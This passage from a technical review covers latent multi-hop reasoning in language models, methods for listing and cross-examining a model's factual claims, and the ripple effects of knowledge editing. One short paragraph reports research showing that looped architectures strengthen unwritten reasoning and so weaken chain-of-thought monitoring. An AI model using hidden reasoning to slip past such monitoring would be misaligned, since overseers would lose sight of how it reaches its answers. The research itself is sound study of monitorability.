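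Perhaps the information moves to the last position before the first hop is complete. In five of the six models, Biran and colleagues detected the transfer earlier in failures, for instance at layer 20 instead of 29 in Llama 3 70B. But their knockout test was more lenient for failures, where any change in the text counted, than for correct answers, where the block had to eliminate the right answer. This leniency could account for part of the difference in layers.

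In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that doesn't involve a delay. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, and on two-hop queries that used only 95% of those facts. The model learned to answer new two-hop queries when the second fact came from that 95%, but accuracy stayed near chance when it came from the other 5%, which the model had learned only in isolation. Which group the first fact came from mattered much less.

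These models had identified the bridge entity by layer 5. But on single-fact questions, they had also identified the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only had to convert it into an output. Training on isolated facts therefore did not require the upper layers to learn those facts. When Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on the facts those layers had not learned, presented as hidden states and without any two-hop examples, accuracy on the failing queries rose substantially.

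This keeps the more plausible half of the 2024 explanation, that upper layers lack facts which lower layers have. The second hop always comes late, whether the model succeeds or fails, so success depends on whether the upper layers have the particular fact. That would explain the results in the table. The evidence comes from tiny models with artificial data, but larger models behave similarly when they learn new facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining. Pretraining may store a fact in more places, which would also fit Hochman and colleagues' finding that most facts have a second, deeper route.

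### Sending results back to the early layers

If the early layers have facts that the upper layers lack, a model could use the early layers twice. Zhang and colleagues did this by giving the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so that each prompt passes through the same set of layers twice. Accuracy rose to 97% on queries where only the second fact was missing from the two-hop training data, and to 84% where both were missing. With natural-language facts from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%. This looped transformer does roughly what back-patching does by hand, but on every prompt and without anyone having to pick the right pair of layers.

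*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), which Globerson coauthored, takes a different approach to the same goal. The method splits the input into chunks of a few tokens. When a chunk reaches the second-to-last layer, a small added module converts its hidden states into a short thought in plain text. After "10 dozen doughnuts every day", for example, the thought might be "10*12=120". If there is nothing to work out yet, the module writes only an end marker. A second module compresses the thought into a fixed-size state, and the model adds this state to the next chunk just after the first layer. Later tokens can therefore use the result in nearly all of the network's layers, and the prompt doesn't get longer.

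For training, a stronger model or a set of rules marks the earliest point in each question where a reasoning step becomes possible. Because the correct thoughts are available in advance, the model can process all chunks in parallel instead of waiting for its own output. The table compares the accuracy of three versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B. GSM is a set of simple math word problems.

| Version | Two-hop, facts from fine-tuning | Two-hop, facts already known | GSM |
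|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 33.47% | 31.92% | 34.11% |
| Thinking States | 54.91% | 43.05% | 42.22% |
| Written reasoning | 54.79% | 43.07% | 60.50% |

On two-hop questions, Thinking States match the accuracy of written reasoning and run about 1.2 times as fast. On math problems they run 2.66 times as fast but remain 18 points behind. Part of that gap arises because the question in a math problem often comes only in the last sentence, by which time the model may have computed the wrong quantity. When Amos and colleagues put the question at the start of the problems the model had failed, overall accuracy rose to 48.65%.

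The return to early layers seems to matter. On the math problems, accuracy fell by almost 20 points when the thoughts came from a shallow layer instead of a deep one. The two-hop questions had no such test, and the gain there might come just from training the model to name the bridge entity. The method is only partly latent, since each thought passes through readable text, which helps anyone who wants to check the model's reasoning.

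### Latent reasoning in newer models

The models in *Hopping Too Late* are now a poor guide to what the best models can do without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested larger models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The questions combine facts that rarely occur together, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. On two-hop questions, GPT-4 scored 9.7%, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34% on three-hop questions, but every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's reasoning mode cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt forced immediate answers and marked any response with visible reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that some answers used hidden reasoning.

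The scores for Gemini and Opus were measured with filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Gemini's two-hop score was 46%, 14 points lower. Filler gives a model more positions to compute in, but in an ordinary transformer it adds no layers, and early layers still cannot use a result from a late one. If Gemini 3 Pro works this way, the 14-point gain did not come from a longer chain of steps, and a shortage of layers was not the only reason for its failures. The extra positions might still have helped it finish the first hop in fewer layers.

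Smaller models still struggle. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a question stated in seven short sentences. The prompt gave three people's birth years, linked three other people to them with "same year" statements, and asked for a birth year. The largest runs did slightly better than guessing, but this advantage mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of background text accompanied the question.

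OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that unwritten reasoning improves as models get better at predicting text in pretraining, and with some changes to their architecture. One such change is looping, which sends a model's hidden states through the same layers more than once. A leading commercial model may already use it, since draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer.

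## Listing, checking and editing what a model knows: experiments on its answers

Blocking attention and moving hidden states require access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give for their strongest models. Anyone who can send a prompt can study a model's answers. Answers are also what users receive, whereas a hidden state may contain "Apple" even when the model outputs something else. But an answer doesn't show how the model produced it. A model can guess correctly, or answer wrongly even though it has the facts it needs, as with two-hop queries.

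Roi Cohen's three studies with Globerson, all from 2023, tried to list the facts a model can state, detect its false claims, and find out what else changes when someone edits one of those facts.

### Crawling outward from one name

Researchers usually test a model's knowledge with questions written in advance, so they miss facts they didn't think to ask about. In *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 only a name and had it supply both the relations and the answers. Their method, LMCRAWL, produces a graph of statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Alan Turing", "educated at", "King's College". They counted anything the model stated as a belief, and as knowledge if it was also true.

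For Turing, the crawl first collects alternative names by having GPT-3 complete "Alan Turing is also known as", which might produce "The father of computing". It then gives GPT-3 a prompt that shows seven Wikidata entities, each with a list of its relations, and ends with Turing's name. GPT-3 continues with relations that suit Turing, including "educated at". It then rewords each relation, because a model may recall a fact under one wording and miss it under another. For every wording, GPT-3 generates objects, such as King's College and Sherborne School for "educated at". LMCRAWL keeps an object only if at least two wordings of the relation produce it. The crawl can then start a second round from these objects.

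Cohen and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a way to decline to answer. They found Wikidata facts that it got wrong, such as the birthplace of the footballer Ferydoon Zandi, and put questions about five of them into the prompt with "Don't know" as the answer, along with five questions that it had answered correctly. If GPT-3 then answers "Don't know" to a question about Turing, nothing is added to the graph. These examples make GPT-3 more cautious, but they don't separate facts that it never learned from facts that were wrong in its training data.

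The team used 140 starting entities, 20 to design the method and 120 to test it. Of the test entities, 100 came from 25 categories, and many of these entities were obscure. For them, 83.3% of the facts in one-step graphs and 82.0% in two-step graphs were correct. For the other 20, which were famous, the figures were 91.5% and 90.9%. Without the rewording and the "Don't know" examples, the figures for the 100 entities were 54.6% and 43.4%. In two-step graphs for the 20 design entities, the "Don't know" examples cut the average number of correct facts from 88 to 46. Adding rewording raised that number to 70 and increased the share of facts that were correct from 72.4% to 86.4%.

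A program checked most facts in the two-step graphs of the 100 entities by testing whether the object appeared near the top of a Google search. A manual check found that 4.1% of the facts the program accepted were false and 22% of those it rejected were true. Cohen and colleagues infer that they probably underestimated precision. But at a precision of about 82%, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so the reported figure is probably about right.

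The researchers could not measure recall, the share of GPT-3's facts that the crawl finds, because nobody has a complete list of those facts. Wikidata can't serve as that list because it lacks many of the correct facts in GPT-3's answers, such as how many championships the Boston Celtics had won, and covers some entities far better than others. The researchers therefore report the number of correct facts instead of recall.

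Larger crawls have not solved this problem. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) extracted 101 million facts from GPT-4o-mini for $3,500, mainly by requesting everything about an entity in one prompt. In a sample, web evidence confirmed 31% of the facts and contradicted 7%, while 61% were merely plausible.

Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, limited the crawl to ancient Babylon to see whether it would end. With GPT-4.1-mini, all ten standard runs ended, after about 1,700 entities on average, but only about a third of the entity names matched exactly between any two runs. Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 entities after 96 hours and was still producing more, mostly invented ones. The size of a crawl is therefore a poor measure of how much a model knows.

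Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a sample of the claims. In a random sample from GPT-5-mini, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, refuted 1.2% and could not settle 30.5%. The share supported is lower than LMCRAWL's 82–92%, but LLMPEDIA's crawl went much further from its starting point. The evidence supported 94.0% of claims one step from the start and only 56.0% six steps away.

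GPT-5-mini's precision is 97.1% if one leaves out the claims that the evidence could not settle. This figure shouldn't be compared with LMCRAWL's precision, because Cohen and colleagues generally counted a fact as correct only if they could confirm it. Saeed and Razniewski concede that the unsettled claims could be either obscure knowledge or plausible inventions, so they are too generous when they argue that the model's main failing is omitting facts rather than stating false ones. A fact's absence from an article also doesn't show that the model lacks it, so recall remains unmeasured.

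### Cross-examining a claim

LMCRAWL lets a model decline to answer. In *LM vs LM* (2023), Cohen, Hamri and colleagues instead tried to catch false claims after a model had made them, without consulting any outside source. One model, the examiner, cross-examines the model that made the claim, the examinee. The same model can play both roles with different prompts.

Suppose the examinee has claimed that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. In the setup stage, the examiner receives this claim and writes questions to test it. When asked who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee now answers "Hymenaeus". When asked whether Hera has any connection with marriage, it answers that she is the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family.

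The examiner can then ask up to five rounds of follow-up questions. Here it asks about Hymenaeus, and the examinee again describes him as the god of marriage. The examiner finally concludes that the claim is incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, as happened for 9–15% of claims, the method rejects the claim.

The tests used 1,000 questions from each of four datasets: LAMA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. ChatGPT and GPT-3 each examined their own claims, and ChatGPT also examined those of LLaMA 7B. Cohen and colleagues compared the method with simpler checks, such as asking the model whether it was sure or rejecting answers it gave a low probability. The table shows the results for GPT-3 as F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall, the share of false claims that the method rejected.

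| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 28.9 | 31.8 | 32.3 | 34.8 |
| Option to answer "I don't know" | 42.5 | 46.7 | 52.0 | 43.7 |
| The same option, with examples | 56.2 | 60.1 | 63.2 | 50.6 |
| Probability of the answer | 53.2 | 53.9 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| One cross-examination | 74.1 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 72.2 |
| Majority of three | 79.3 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 76.4 |
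| No follow-up questions | 73.7 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 68.3 |

The study's main result is that cross-examination detects over 70% of false claims with over 80% precision. These figures refer to the majority vote, which caught 71–84% of false claims across the three pairings, with 79–88% precision. A single examination by GPT-3 caught only 65–70%. On LAMA, about 200 of GPT-3's 1,000 claims were false. The vote would catch roughly 157 of them and wrongly reject about 38 true claims.

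Follow-up questions seem to help less than repeating the examination. Compared with one full examination, dropping the follow-ups lowers GPT-3's F1 by 0.2 to 3.9 points. Cohen and colleagues argue that follow-ups matter a great deal, because F1 on Natural Questions falls from 78.0 to 68.3 without them. But the 78.0 comes from a majority vote over three examinations, and the 68.3 appears to come from a single one, since the three examinations differed only in their randomly sampled follow-up questions.

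Cross-examination has trouble detecting a false claim when the examinee's other answers are consistent with it. In one case, the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. Asked how many vertices an octahedron has, it again answered eight and added that three edges meet at each. Both answers are true of a cube, so the examiner had no contradiction to find. Cohen and colleagues read 96 transcripts and found false supporting answers in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim. If the examiner and examinee are the same model, they may also share the same mistake.

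### Consistency checks on newer models

Most later work checks consistency more simply, by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how well they agree. *Decoding Memories* (2025) describes such checks as strong detectors in many domains and treats the amount of computation they need as their main drawback, but evidence from 2026 suggests a more basic problem.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, varied the prompts for multiple-choice questions, for instance by shuffling the options. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, accuracy stayed almost the same, but models changed their answers to more than half of the questions. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, they tended to make the same mistakes whatever the prompt. Existing detection methods turned out to measure consistency rather than correctness, so they can flag unstable guesses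 like those on Med-HALT but miss misconceptions that a model repeats every time.

The additional training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to make this worse. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five models before and after this training on 22,267 factual questions. Afterwards, the models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers to which they assigned a probability of at least 95%. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions behind these errors, 68.4% of the errors recurred with the same false name.

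They also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. It scored 0.78 at separating right from wrong answers before the training and 0.51 after it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Looking inside the model with vocabulary projections did not help much either. Confident errors and confident correct answers both settled in roughly the last 15% of layers, with no early sign of which answers were wrong.

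This is strong evidence against resampling as a check on current assistants. It is weaker evidence against cross-examination, because an examiner asks different questions and might expose an error that resampling only repeats. Still, *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) points out that many false statements contradict nothing else the model outputs. One remedy is to compare answers from different models. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a method, SAC3, that does this and also rewords the question. It should work as long as the models don't share a misconception.

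### What else should change when one fact changes

Knowledge editing aims to correct a wrong or outdated fact in a model without retraining the whole model. Earlier tests checked that the edited model stated the new fact under various wordings and that unrelated facts stayed the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) also tested the facts that follow from an edit, called its ripple effects. The paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria, which the table applies to an invented edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince.

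| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson" include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
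| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The last criterion shows that the correct ripple effects of an edit are partly a matter of convention. If Carminowe is Prince's full sibling, they must have the same mother, so the recorded mother of at least one of them has to change. One of the benchmark's logical rules infers a person's mother from a sibling's, but the example treats Prince's mother as unaffected.

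The abstract gives a total of 5,000 edits, but the breakdown adds up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts from Wikidata, 1,000 false changes to random facts and 1,000 false changes to facts about popular entities. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions whose underlying facts the model could already recall before the edit. Low scores therefore reflect a failure to carry the change through to related facts, rather than missing background knowledge.

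They tested three methods that change a model's weights. ROME alters one weight matrix $W$ in an MLP sublayer:

$$W' = W + uv^\top$$

For an input vector $k$, this changes the output by $u(v^\top k)$. ROME chooses $v$ so that the change is large when $k$ represents the edited subject, and $u$ so that the change leads to the new answer. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. MEND trains a second network to convert an ordinary training gradient into a small, targeted change.

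Average accuracy for these methods ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the type of edit. Accuracy on aliases was always at least 86.8%. Logical generalization was much less reliable. With ROME on GPT-J, its accuracy was 53.8% for random facts but 5.5% for popular entities, which have more connected facts to update. On GPT-2, MEND did better than ROME at logical generalization (39.1% against 26.5%) but much worse at the second kind of composition (13.6% against 37.7%).

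A much simpler method, in-context editing, did better. It leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". Averaged over the three types of edit, it beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, and by 29 points on LLaMA 7B. Its failures were also less harmful. When LLaMA failed a test after in-context editing, it declined to answer in 71% of cases and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in 18%. After ROME, the figures were 45% and 34.5%. However, in-context editing requires every relevant prompt to include the edit.

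### Why edits spread to the wrong facts

ROME's formula suggests one reason for its failures. A question about Carminowe's siblings produces a different input from a question about Prince's, so $v^\top k$ is probably small and the edit has little effect. When asked about the founder of Paisley Park Records, the model may not identify Prince until after the edited layer, a timing problem like the one in two-hop queries. A fact in the prompt avoids this problem because attention can reach it from every layer.

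Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a measure that would predict which related facts change. For a fact $x$ with question $q_x$ and answer $a_x$, and a related fact $y$, they computed

$$\cos\left(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\right)$$

Each gradient gives the direction of change in the weights $\theta$ that would make that answer more likely. If the two gradients have a high cosine similarity, nearly the same change would make both answers more likely. This similarity correlated with success on ripple questions, with correlations as high as 0.85 in some settings.

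It also helps explain some strange errors. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". A statement and its negation have very similar gradients, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely. The models also tended to give "Syria" as the language he speaks. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they showed correlation but not causation.

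Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, use "ripple effect" to mean unwanted damage. They found that edits mostly disturb facts whose vector representations resemble that of the edited fact, even when there is no logical connection. With the best existing method, 16.51% of unrelated facts were severely affected. Both studies suggest that an edit affects other facts according to how similar they are to the edited fact inside the network, which only sometimes matches how the facts are related in the world.

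Newer editing methods are designed to control this spread. AlphaEdit restricts the change in weights to directions that preserve a chosen set of other facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes JNO, which plans each edit together with nearby facts that should change or stay the same. JNO also rejects edits that it predicts will go wrong, about 4% of requests. The table gives percentages for Llama 3 8B on 839 edits to facts about popular entities.

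| Method | Edited fact itself | Logical generalization | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 43.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

These scores are not comparable with those from 2023. Huang and colleagues gave every method neighbouring facts along with each edit, which should make the ripple questions easier. They also applied the edits to the same model in successive batches, so later edits could damage earlier ones. Even with the extra facts, JNO failed more than a quarter of the tests in each of the three ripple columns. The main comparison leaves out in-context editing, so it doesn't show whether changing the weights now works better than stating the new fact in the prompt.
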